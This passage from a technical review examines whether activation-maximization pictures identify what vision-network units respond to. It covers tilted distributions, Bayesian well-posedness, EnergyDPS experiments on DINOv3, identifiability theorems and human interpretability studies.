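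The model also has built-in assumptions. Its architecture applies the same features at eight orientations, and its training data are photographs of everyday scenes. When Khosla and Wehbe removed every photograph of a person from the training data, the model of the face area still responded more strongly to heads than to any other concept. The number of voxels matched to heads fell only from 2,192 to 1,935. But the optimized images they show for this model contain concentric circles instead of faces. Two models that respond to heads in photographs can therefore produce different optimized images, even when the search uses no image prior.

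## Is the problem well-posed when the answer is a distribution of images?

Most of the searches so far return one image per run, and that image can change completely when the unit changes only slightly. We can instead ask for a probability distribution over images that gives more probability than the prior does to images that excite the unit, and view it by drawing a few samples. One such distribution satisfies all three of Hadamard's conditions, and the proofs are short.

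### Adding noise to the search

An early method of this kind was Plug and Play Generative Networks, which Nguyen and colleagues describe in their survey. Its basic update is

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise of standard deviation ε₃,

where p(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y. The ε₁ term moves the image towards the class, the ε₂ term moves it towards more plausible images, and the noise keeps it moving around. Several older methods are special cases without noise. Setting ε₂ to zero as well gives a search with no prior at all.

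With noise, the search never settles on one image. If the noise matches the step sizes, the search is a Langevin sampler, which visits each region roughly in proportion to its probability. With ε₂ = s, ε₁ = βs and ε₃² = 2s for a small s, the distribution of images eventually becomes approximately proportional to p(x) p(y|x)^β. When β = 1, this is the distribution of images in class y, by Bayes' rule.

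The method treats the three settings as independent and omits the usual correction for finite steps, so its samples follow this distribution only loosely. It works on a generator's latent codes instead of pixels, with a prior over codes that another network has learned. According to the survey, its pictures were more diverse than those from the earlier fc6 generator search, which used no noise.

### The closest distribution with a given mean activation

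For any unit a(x), the *tilted distribution* is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z(β).

The number β ≥ 0 sets the weight of the activation. The normalizer Z(β) is the average of exp(βa(x)) under the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In the Langevin example, a(x) = log p(y|x).

Zhou and colleagues derive this formula by finding the distribution q that is closest to the prior p among those with a mean activation of at least m. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q.

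To see why the answer is q_β, we can write the divergence of any distribution q as

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βE_q[a] − log Z(β),

where E_q[a] is the mean activation under q. Now choose β so that q_β has a mean activation of exactly m. Its own divergence from the prior is then βm − log Z(β). Any other q that reaches the target has a mean of at least m, so its last two terms add up to at least as much. It also has a positive KL(q‖q_β), since this term is zero only for q_β itself. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique solution.

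The proof requires a feasible target m. If m is no higher than the mean activation under the prior, the solution is the prior itself, with β = 0. If m is higher, at most one β gives a mean activation of m, because the mean under q_β rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the activation under q_β. No β does if m is higher than every activation that occurs under the prior.

The normalizer must also be finite. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a continuous activation is bounded, so the normalizer is always finite. It can be infinite when pixel values are unbounded. For example, with a one-pixel image, the activation a(x) = x² and a standard Gaussian prior, q_β is proportional to exp((β − ½)x²), which has a finite integral only if β is below ½.

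For a linear unit and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance C, the tilted distribution is a Gaussian with the same covariance and mean βCw. Tilting therefore shifts the prior in the direction of Cw, the unit's pattern.

### Stability

Suppose retraining turns a(x) into b(x), and the two differ by at most δ at every input. Call their tilted distributions q_a and q_b and their normalizers Z_a and Z_b. Then

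log(q_a(x)/q_b(x)) = β(a(x) − b(x)) + log(Z_b/Z_a).

The first term on the right lies between −βδ and βδ. So does the second, because exp(βb(x)) is always within a factor of e^(βδ) of exp(βa(x)), and their averages must be too. The sum is therefore at most 2βδ at every input. The divergence is an average of this sum, so

KL(q_a‖q_b) ≤ 2βδ.

A longer argument improves the bound to (βδ)²/2, which is smaller whenever βδ is less than 4.

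In the earlier example with two peaks, retraining lowered the dog's activation from 1.00 to 0.98 and left the car's at 0.99, and the maximizer jumped from one to the other. If the prior gives the two pictures equal probability and we ignore all others, the odds of dog to car under the tilted distribution are e^(0.01β) before retraining and e^(−0.01β) after it:

| β | Dog before | Dog after |
|---|---|---|
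| 10 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 100 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At β = 10, the distribution hardly changes. The divergence is 0.005, well within both bounds (0.4 and 0.02). At β = 1,000, the jump returns. As β grows further, the tilted distribution concentrates on the inputs with the highest activation. If the prior gives every image some probability, however small, it loses its influence in this limit, and the result is the same noise an unregularized search for the maximum would produce.

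### Bayesian inverse problems

Researchers on inverse problems had already changed the question in this way. *The Bayesian Approach to Inverse Problems* (Dashti and Stuart, 2013) defines the solution as the probability distribution of the unknown given the data. When there are more unknowns than equations, this distribution weights each of the many inputs that fit. Andrew Stuart's earlier *Inverse problems* (2010) calls such a problem well-posed if the distribution exists, is unique, and responds to a small change in the data by changing at most a fixed multiple of that amount. A textbook chapter by Sanz-Alonso, Stuart and Taeb also covers small changes to the forward model, which are the counterpart of retraining a network.

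Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, argues that Stuart's condition on the rate of change is too strict. This condition can fail just because someone records the cube of a measurement, since recovering the original value requires a cube root, which is infinitely steep at zero. Like Hadamard, Latz requires only continuity, and he proves that the distribution changes continuously under conditions that mostly concern the noise and allow the forward model to be a black box.

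This result applies to the equation a(x) = t, which many images solve. If we treat t as a measurement with Gaussian noise, the images that could have produced it form a unique distribution that changes continuously with t. But an artificial network has no such noise, so we have to invent the noise level. We also have to invent a value for β, because nothing determines it the way an instrument's accuracy determines how much the data should count against the prior in an ordinary Bayesian problem.

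Latz also shows that stability depends on how we measure the distance between distributions. Without noise, the distribution can collapse onto a single image. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of images, so two collapsed distributions are as far apart as possible even if their images differ only slightly in one pixel. They are close under a Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the images are.

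The bound of 2βδ requires two units to be similar at every input, including noise that no camera would produce. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) proves bounds that use the average difference under the prior instead, so differences on implausible images have little effect. These bounds grow as the distribution concentrates, and Sprungk shows that the actual sensitivity grows too, including sensitivity to changes in the prior.

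For example, suppose one image in a million under the prior gives an activation of 20 and all others give 0. With β = 1, tilting multiplies the weight of the rare images by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so they make up 99.8 percent of the tilted distribution. A second prior that lacks these images but is otherwise the same differs from the first by only one part in a million, yet the two tilted distributions barely overlap. Two image models that produce equally good photographs could differ in this way.

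### Why the most probable image can be unrepresentative

A MAP search returns the most probable image, called the mode. In high dimensions, the mode can be unlike anything the distribution normally produces. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence will almost certainly never occur, because sequences with about 600 heads are far more numerous, although each one is less probable.

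If each of an image's 150,528 values independently follows a standard Gaussian distribution, with zero as mid-grey, the density is highest at a uniform grey image, but samples are almost never close to it. Each value adds 1 on average to the squared length, so the lengths of samples are near √150,528, or 388, and rarely differ from this by more than 2. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound which implies that the chance of a length below 194, half the typical length, is less than 1 in 10^9,193.

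The mode of a distribution can lack features that its samples have. One example is the energy model of a complex cell with two perpendicular filters of length 1. Tilting the Gaussian prior with β = 0.495 raises the variance along the two filters from 1 to 100 and leaves the other directions unchanged, so the mean activation rises from 2 to 200. The samples contain the cell's stripes in every phase, but the mode is still the grey image, which has an activation of zero.

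For a linear unit with the same prior, the mode is more useful. It is βw, a clean picture of the filter, while each sample is βw plus noise of length 388. If βw has length 10, it would be invisible in a single sample, and reducing the noise to the same length as βw would take an average of about 1,500 samples. Samples are therefore not always easier to interpret than the mode, but they show what can vary.

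### Hard thresholds and soft tilting

Researchers who search a dataset for the images that excite a unit most are using a hard threshold. They keep every image above some activation and discard the rest. A small example shows how this differs from tilting. Take four images with activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with a prior probability of 25 percent, and require a mean activation of 2.5:

| Method | Activation 0 | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Divergence from prior |
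|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep images above 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Tilt with β = 1.01 | 3.1% | 8.6% | 23.5% | 64.8% | 0.45 |

The derivation guarantees that tilting stays closer to the prior. Tilting is also less sensitive to the target. The tilted distribution changes smoothly with β, whereas raising the threshold from 1 to 2 removes half of the thresholded distribution and makes the divergence of the old distribution from the new one infinite.

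Zhou and colleagues compared a hard threshold with tilting on points in a plane. Their prior had four clusters, and the activation depended only on a point's direction from the centre. At a mean activation of 7 out of a possible 8, the total variation distance from the prior was 0.62 with the hard threshold and 0.51 with tilting. Raising the target by 0.08 changed the hard distribution by 0.035 and the tilted one by 0.019. The hard threshold also put more probability just above the cutoff. At a mean of 5, the differences were smaller, and the two methods put nearly equal probability just above the cutoff.

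These results favour tilting for reaching a given mean activation while staying close to the prior. But if the question is which photographs activate a unit above a certain level, a hard threshold answers it exactly.

A second test in the plane compared ways of finding the points, including choosing the most activating points from a finite pool, searching with a regularizer, and using EnergyDPS, the paper's own sampler for the tilted distribution. EnergyDPS stayed closest to the prior at every target. However, the regularizer favoured points higher up in the plane regardless of where the four clusters lay, so the regularized search was bound to depart from the prior. EnergyDPS also used an exact formula for the prior, which nobody has for photographs.

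### How EnergyDPS approximates the tilted distribution

EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model as the prior. At each step, the model estimates the clean image behind the current noisy one. EnergyDPS then computes the gradient of the unit's activation on this estimate with respect to the noisy image, and moves the noisy image along that gradient to raise the activation.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler of this general type would be exact if it used the right correction at every noise level. That correction depends on all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, but EnergyDPS uses a single estimate. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a dog image with activation 10 or a car image with activation 0. With β = 1, the exact method would score it as log(½e¹⁰ + ½), or about 9.3. The single estimate is a blend of the dog and the car, which might have an activation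 of only 1. Zhou and colleagues accept this error because a more accurate correction would require training another network for each feature and each β.

They also switch the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a cap. This amounts to tilting by the smaller of a(x) and the cap, so every image above the cap gets the same tilt.

### Tests on DINOv3

The main experiment used features that a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, had found in an intermediate layer of DINOv3. Each feature has an activation at every position in the image. Zhou and colleagues defined the unit as 0.3 times the highest of these activations plus 0.7 times their average (counting negative values as zero), which favours images that show the feature in many places.

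Their comparison of EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer on 100 features, described earlier, also included MACO, which reached a similar average activation of 16.5. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On NRQM, another such measure, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer both scored about 6.8 and MACO scored 4.5. In a later layer, EnergyDPS scored only slightly higher than MACO on QualiCLIP (0.428 against 0.427).

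Two AI models rated the images on the same scale as the four people. All six raters looked at four images at a time without knowing which method had made them, and also described what the images had in common:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
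| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Every rater gave EnergyDPS the highest score, but its lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 for the first person to 2.55 for the third. The human averages in the paper's main text, including the 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS mentioned earlier, match the averages for only the first three people. With the fourth included, the averages are 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods.

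The ratings measure how readable the images are, not how accurately they show what the feature responds to. As with the lawn mower's grass, the prior could add something the feature does not respond to in every image, and raters could still agree on it and give a high score.

Four samples are also too few to reliably show the less common kinds of image. If one kind makes up 10 percent of the tilted distribution, four independent samples will include none of it about 66 percent of the time. Drawing more samples is slow, since EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

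### The answer depends on β and the prior

The tilted distribution is unique only after someone chooses β and the prior. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues generated images at increasing levels of activation. At low levels, the images showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. At high levels, they consistently showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. A researcher who looked at only one level could call the feature a court detector or a ball detector, depending on the level.

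Even the distribution closest to the prior may be far from it. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, ordinary samples from the diffusion model had an average activation of 0.001. Samples with an average activation of 6 were already far from ordinary ones on a standard measure of the distance between sets of images, and samples with an average of 16 were more than twice as far.

The researchers tested the effect of the prior by replacing their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. Each prior gives a unique tilted distribution as the target, but the two targets differ.

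Their experiment with added text guidance can be understood in the same way. The text described a great white shark, and the program sampled from a distribution proportional to

p(x) exp(βa(x) + ηf(x)),

where f(x) measures how well the image matches the text and η sets the strength of this term. We can group p(x) exp(ηf(x)) together and treat it as a new prior that favours sharks. As noted earlier, stronger text guidance changed the images greatly but barely affected the feature's activation. Replacing the text with a reference photograph had a similar effect, pulling the samples towards that photograph. Someone who saw only the final images and their activations could easily attribute the shark to the feature.

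A prior over natural images can also hide inputs that matter. Suppose a noise pattern gives an activation of 50, ordinary images give 0, and the prior probability of the pattern is 10^−1,000. Tilting multiplies its weight by e^(50β), so the pattern remains rare until β reaches about 46. A search without a prior might find it within a few hundred steps. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss unnatural evidence relevant to the model. This matters to someone who wants to know whether an attacker could trigger the unit, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know how the unit behaves on photographs.

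## How much of a unit's behaviour can be identified from its most exciting inputs?

Suppose a unit has exactly one most exciting input, that input is stable under small changes, and a search has found it. This solves the input problem, but to interpret the unit we still have to infer how it responds to every other input.

Let E(a) be everything the viewer learns about unit a, such as one or more optimized inputs and their activations. If E(a) = E(b), the evidence can't distinguish unit a from unit b. A unit's response function is identifiable within a class of functions if no other function in the class produces the same evidence. A property of the unit, such as "responds to fur", is identifiable if the functions in the class that produce the same evidence either all have it or all lack it, so a property can be identifiable even when the response function isn't.

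For example, let x be the fraction of an image that shows fur, and consider two units that depend only on x:

| Fraction of fur, x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, x¹⁰ | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 1 |
| Second unit, 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ | 0 | 0.651 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |

Suppose two units' activations both rise from 0 to 1 as fur fills more of the image. A search that runs long enough returns an image full of fur for either unit. If we already know that only fur matters and that the activation never falls as fur increases, we can conclude that more fur means more activation. But we can't tell from these images that the first unit barely activates when half the image is fur, while the second is already close to its maximum.

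### What the highest and lowest points determine

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues prove general theorems about this kind of ambiguity. They consider images with values from 0 to 1 and units with activations in the same range. The viewer receives an input with the lowest activation, an input with the highest, and both activations. A *decoder* is any rule that uses this information to predict the activation for every possible image. Its error is the largest difference between predicted and true activation on any image.

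One decoder always predicts the value halfway between the lowest and highest activations, regardless of the pictures. Its error is therefore at most half the range.

Theorem 1 shows that no decoder can guarantee an error of less than half the range, even for a viewer who knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any decoder and any unit, another unit in the same class produces the same evidence, and the decoder is wrong about that other unit by at least half the range. The proof uses two functions with the same extremes. At one input between those extremes, the first function is at its lowest value and the second is at its highest. The decoder has the same evidence in both cases, so it makes the same prediction, which must be at least half the range away from one of the two values. The fur units nearly reach this limit, since every prediction at x = 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.499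 for one of them.

The functions in the proof consist of a few straight pieces, and a ReLU network can compute them exactly. They also never fall as x increases, so knowing that the unit is monotone doesn't help identify its behaviour.

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the viewer only has to say whether the activation at a new image is closer to the highest value or the lowest. Again, every decoder fails on at least one image for some unit that fits the evidence, unless the unit is constant. The theorems and their extensions give these answers for different kinds of prior knowledge:

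| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer always predict its activation to any chosen accuracy? | Can the viewer always tell high from low? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimize its expected error | No | No |
| It is monotone | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| Its activation changes at no more than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
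| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Convexity is a strong assumption. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, which rules out the second fur unit. The paper proves that even for convex functions, an error of at least a quarter of the range is unavoidable, and a slightly different example raises this to nearly half. In that example, one function is the straight line x, and the other stays at zero until x = 0.98 and then rises steeply to 1. Both are convex and have the same extremes, but at x = 0.98 they differ by 0.98, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

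### Why weighted sums fail too

The row for weighted sums may seem to contradict the first example in this report, where the best input of fixed norm was the unit's own filter. The difference comes from the constraint. Geirhos and colleagues limit each pixel separately, which hides the sizes of the weights, as the box did in an earlier example. Take two pixels between 0 and 1 and the units

a(x) = 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01 and b(x) = 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99.

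Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at (0, 1) and their highest, 1, at (1, 0). For an all-white image, (1, 1), the first unit has an activation of 0.99 and the second has an activation of 0.01.

The best input therefore reveals only the sign of each weight. The difference between the highest and lowest activations gives us the sum of the weights' absolute values, but not how that total is divided among the weights, for example in a unit with 150,528 inputs.

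The paper notes that a regularizer could make such units identifiable. If we measure pixels from mid-grey and use a squared L2 penalty strong enough to keep them within their limits, the two pictures are proportional to (0.99, −0.01) and (0.01, −0.99), which are easy to tell apart. The regularizer makes the pictures more informative here because it makes each pixel's contrast proportional to the size of its weight. But the viewer can recover the unit from its picture only by knowing in advance that it is a weighted sum, because other increasing functions of the same sum can produce the same pattern.

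### How much a limit on the rate of change helps

A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its activation never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Suppose the activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Halfway between, it can have risen to at most L/2, and it must be at least 1 − L/2 in order to reach 1 in time:

| L | Possible activations at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 only |
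| 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 2 or more | 0 to 1 |

When L = 1, the function must be a straight line, so the two extremes identify it completely. When L = 1.2, the viewer can tell high from low for any x below 0.41 or above 0.59. When L is 2 or more, the extremes do not constrain the function's value at the midpoint, and the unavoidable error is again half the range.

Image classifiers are usually far from the favourable end of this scale, as adversarial examples show. Suppose changing every pixel by at most 0.01 can take some unit from its lowest activation to its highest. If we measure distance by the largest change in any pixel, L is then at least 100. A Lipschitz constant of 100 guarantees an activation above 0.5 only for images in which every pixel is within 0.005 of its value in the maximizer, and no ordinary photograph is that close to an optimized input.

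### Guarantees and typical cases

The theorems show that a misleading counterpart exists for every unit, but not how often training produces one. Suppose 95 percent of trained units whose optimized input shows fur also respond to fur in photographs. A viewer who predicts this for every such unit will be right 95 percent of the time, and the theorems will still be true. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this gap but leave it open, since closing it would require knowing which functions training tends to produce. They correctly argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but such functions may still be rare in practice.

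The theorems also count errors on any image, including images nobody will ever see. The error is sometimes smaller when averaged over likely inputs. If the fraction of fur in photographs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two fur units have average activations of 0.09 and 0.91, so every decoder has an average error of at least 0.41 for one of them. But if nearly every photograph has either less than 1 percent fur or more than 99 percent, the two units differ by less than 0.1 on nearly all photographs, and confusing them does little harm. So how much we can learn about a unit's behaviour from its most exciting input depends on which inputs the unit will receive.

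Viewers often see several pictures instead of one. The paper points out that its argument also applies to five or ten local maximizers, and to the photographs that activate a unit most, because two functions can agree at all of those inputs and still differ nearby. More examples narrow the possibilities when combined with a known Lipschitz constant, but we can't cover the whole space this way, because coming within 0.1 of every possible image in every pixel would take 5^150,528 test images.

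The theory favours activation maximization in one respect, because it assumes that the viewer is given the true highest and lowest points, whereas a real search may return only a local maximizer.

### Do optimized inputs and photographs take the same route?

Photographs are a tiny part of the space of images, so an optimized input could be a good guide to how a unit responds to photographs even if it is a poor guide to how the unit responds to other images. This is more plausible if the network produces the high activation in the same way for optimized inputs and photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether it does in Inception-V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They studied its class outputs because we know what these should respond to.

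They picked ten classes at random, made ten optimized inputs for each, and recorded the activations in every layer. They compared these with the activations for photographs of the same class using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the orderings of two lists of numbers match. They scaled the results so that 1 is the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the usual similarity between photographs of different classes.

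In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized inputs scored close to 0. The activations for an optimized "cat" were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for aeroplane photographs were. Similarity rose only in the last third.

To test whether any unfamiliar image would produce this result, the researchers recalculated the scale with two other sets of photographs. One of them, NINCO, contains no objects from the classes the network had learned. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets still had activations more similar to each other than those of optimized inputs were to those of ordinary photographs. Mild unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, though optimized inputs may be much more unfamiliar than any photograph.

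The scale can exaggerate differences in layers where the gap between same-class and different-class correlations is small. If photographs of the same class correlate at 0.12 and photographs of different classes at 0.10, an optimized input that correlates at 0.10 scores 0, although it is only 0.02 below the same-class value. The researchers left out layers where the gap was below 0.01, but small gaps above that threshold would have the same effect.

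They conclude that these pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. The experiment supports this conclusion about how the network reaches its answer. It is weaker evidence against a claim such as "this output responds to cats", which the experimenters took as known from the start. It also tested only one network and one method of making pictures.

A picture that passes this check can still mislead. The paper gives the example of a network trained on photographs that always show cows on grass. The optimized input for a unit that responds only to grass might show a realistic cow on grass. The network would process this picture much like a photograph, but a viewer could wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows.

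Research has shown that someone with access to a network can modify it so that optimization produces different images for its units, while its behaviour on natural images stays essentially unchanged.

One response is to make pictures that the network processes more like photographs. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) do this in *VITAL* by matching the distribution of activations in several layers to that for a set of reference photographs. They report that their pictures are easier to understand than those from earlier methods, including in tests with people.

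But for a class output, the basic version of the method chooses reference photographs by their label, and its objective doesn't include the output's activation. Two outputs that combine the same earlier features with different weights could therefore get the same picture. Görgün and colleagues also describe a version that weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, which makes the picture depend on the unit again. They developed it mainly for hidden units, whose pictures might otherwise show irrelevant features of the reference photographs, such as grass in a beak detector's picture.

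### How well do people predict activations?

Experiments with people can show how useful the pictures are in typical cases. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested channels of GoogLeNet. Participants looked at reference images that activate a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The references were either optimized images or photographs. The researchers took the new photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range to make the task as easy as possible.

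In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later asked participants to predict the effect of changing an image. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a plain square patch over a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the channel more. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time in both tasks.

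| Task | No references | Optimized images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with a single reference image | Not tested | 65% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered copies | 60% | About 67% | About 67% |

The first row shows that optimized images contain information about units, since participants with no other help chose correctly four times out of five. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that researchers had picked for their clear pictures did not produce significantly better results than random ones. Photographs were more useful than optimized images, and participants who saw them gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average.

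The second task is closer to the usual reason for making optimized images, which is to separate the cause of an activation from what merely accompanies it. Participants did not do significantly better with optimized images than with photographs, and did about 7 percentage points better than with no reference images. Always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible, a rule that ignores the unit, was right 63 percent of the time. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the other participants.

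Better pictures might help more. In a similar experiment with covered photographs, described earlier, Fel and colleagues found that pictures made with MACO helped participants but those made with older methods did not. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that participants' success also depended significantly on which of the three networks they were predicting.

These results are consistent with the theorems, because participants only chose between two carefully selected photographs, while a decoder has to be right about every possible image. People may also have good expectations about which units networks usually learn.

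Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs were again more helpful than optimized images wherever they compared the two. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to interpret.

In their most relevant test, the new photographs came from around the 99th percentile at each end of the range, instead of being the strongest and weakest in the dataset. Accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance in both networks tested, and accuracy with photographs as references also dropped sharply. The optimized images had helped people recognize the strongest photographs, but they did not reliably help with those just below, which still activate the unit more than about 99 percent of photographs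 do.

One possible explanation for the pictures is that a unit might respond to different things at different strengths, so the strongest examples don't show what the weaker ones look like. The researchers found no sign of this in the distributions of activations, which tapered off smoothly without a separate peak at high activations. But a smooth distribution doesn't rule it out, because the activations for photographs of dogs and cars can overlap and add up to a single smooth curve.

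### Problems with measuring understanding

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants succeed in the first task partly by elimination. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which show almost nothing about what the unit prefers. Participants still did better than guessing, choosing correctly 60.0 percent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer. They could still reject the new photograph that resembled the weakly activating references.

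The true baseline can therefore be above 50 percent and differ between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored higher than this transformer, 83 percent against 80, but the transformer scored further above its own baseline. The 82 percent for optimized images of GoogLeNet may also include a baseline above 50 percent, so the images that show what a channel responds to may not account for all 32 points above chance.

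Colin and colleagues propose two tasks in which participants can't succeed by ruling out a wrong option. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active. In the other, they describe the feature in words. The final analysis included 377 participants and covered sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Median clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks, where 50 is chance, so people can often locate a feature in a new photograph. But participants saw a MACO picture alongside nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps, so these scores don't show how much the optimized picture contributed.

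Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, which ranked last on the clicking task and on agreement between descriptions. A viewer's certainty is therefore little evidence that a picture identifies the unit's behaviour.

The theorems suggest that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this in the 2023 data on 84 units of GoogLeNet and found at most preliminary support. For each unit, they started gradient ascent from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. A linear unit's gradient wouldn't turn at all. Units whose gradients turned less at the very start were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36). The relation weakened when they included later steps, and a second measure, based on how far the whole path strayed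 from a straight line, was unrelated to interpretability.

### Which unit is a picture best for?

We can also start from a picture and ask which mixture of units it is the best input for. Finding the unit that the picture excites most isn't enough, because different units' activations are on different scales and similar classes, such as hartebeest and impala, share features.

Suppose instead that the objective is v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … minus a known penalty. Its gradient must be zero at a maximizer away from any limits on x. The weights v₁, v₂, … enter the gradient linearly, so we can find the weights that bring it closest to zero by least squares, using a formula instead of a search.

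A one-pixel example shows what can go wrong. Let a₁(x) = x and a₂(x) = x², with a penalty of x². If the picture is x = 1, the derivative is zero whenever v₁ + 2v₂ = 2. Three of the possible solutions are:

| Weights (v₁, v₂) | Objective | At x = 1 | Mixture's activation at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2x − x² | Maximum | −2 |
| (1, 0.5) | x − 0.5x² | Maximum | −0.5 |
| (−2, 2) | x² − 2x | Minimum | 4 |

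The first two mixtures have the same best input but respond differently to other inputs. The third mixture's gradient is also zero at that input, but the input is its worst instead of its best.

Real images have far more pixel values, and each one adds an equation. With 512 channels and 150,528 pixel values, there is usually at most one mixture of channels whose gradient is zero. Finding that mixture can help check whether a picture was made for the unit named in its caption. But the mixture is unique only among weighted sums of those channels. If the true objective were a nonlinear function of a channel, such as its tenth power, the calculation could return the channel with a different weight.

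### One behaviour, many mechanisms

Even if we knew a unit's response to every input, we might not know how the network computes it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

XOR also shows what different amounts of evidence can identify. Suppose we know that the output is always 0 or 1, that (1, 0) is a maximizer, and that (0, 0) is a minimizer. Four functions fit:

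| Function | Output at (0, 1) | Output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first input is 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The first input is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly one input is 1 (XOR) | 1 | 0 |
| At least one input is 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we instead know the complete set of maximizers, (1, 0) and (0, 1), only XOR remains, because the output has just two values. For a unit with graded activations, the complete set of maximizers doesn't determine its activations on other inputs.

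Méloux and colleagues then asked how the network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR. They tested every subnetwork on its own and found 85 *circuits*, subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

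A second strategy started from an algorithm and looked for parts of the network that behave like its steps, even when an experimenter changes their values. Tests of two algorithms found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Even experiments on the network's internal values therefore didn't single out one explanation.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the neurons then had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large one. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

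Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not mind having many explanations, as long as they all make the same correct predictions, and the paper takes this view seriously. But the two fur units still can't be treated as interchangeable, because they make different predictions about ordinary photographs. The view also doesn't justify inferring from an optimized picture that a unit combines detectors for ears and snouts, because that is a claim about the unit's mechanism.

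### From one exciting input to a claim about the unit

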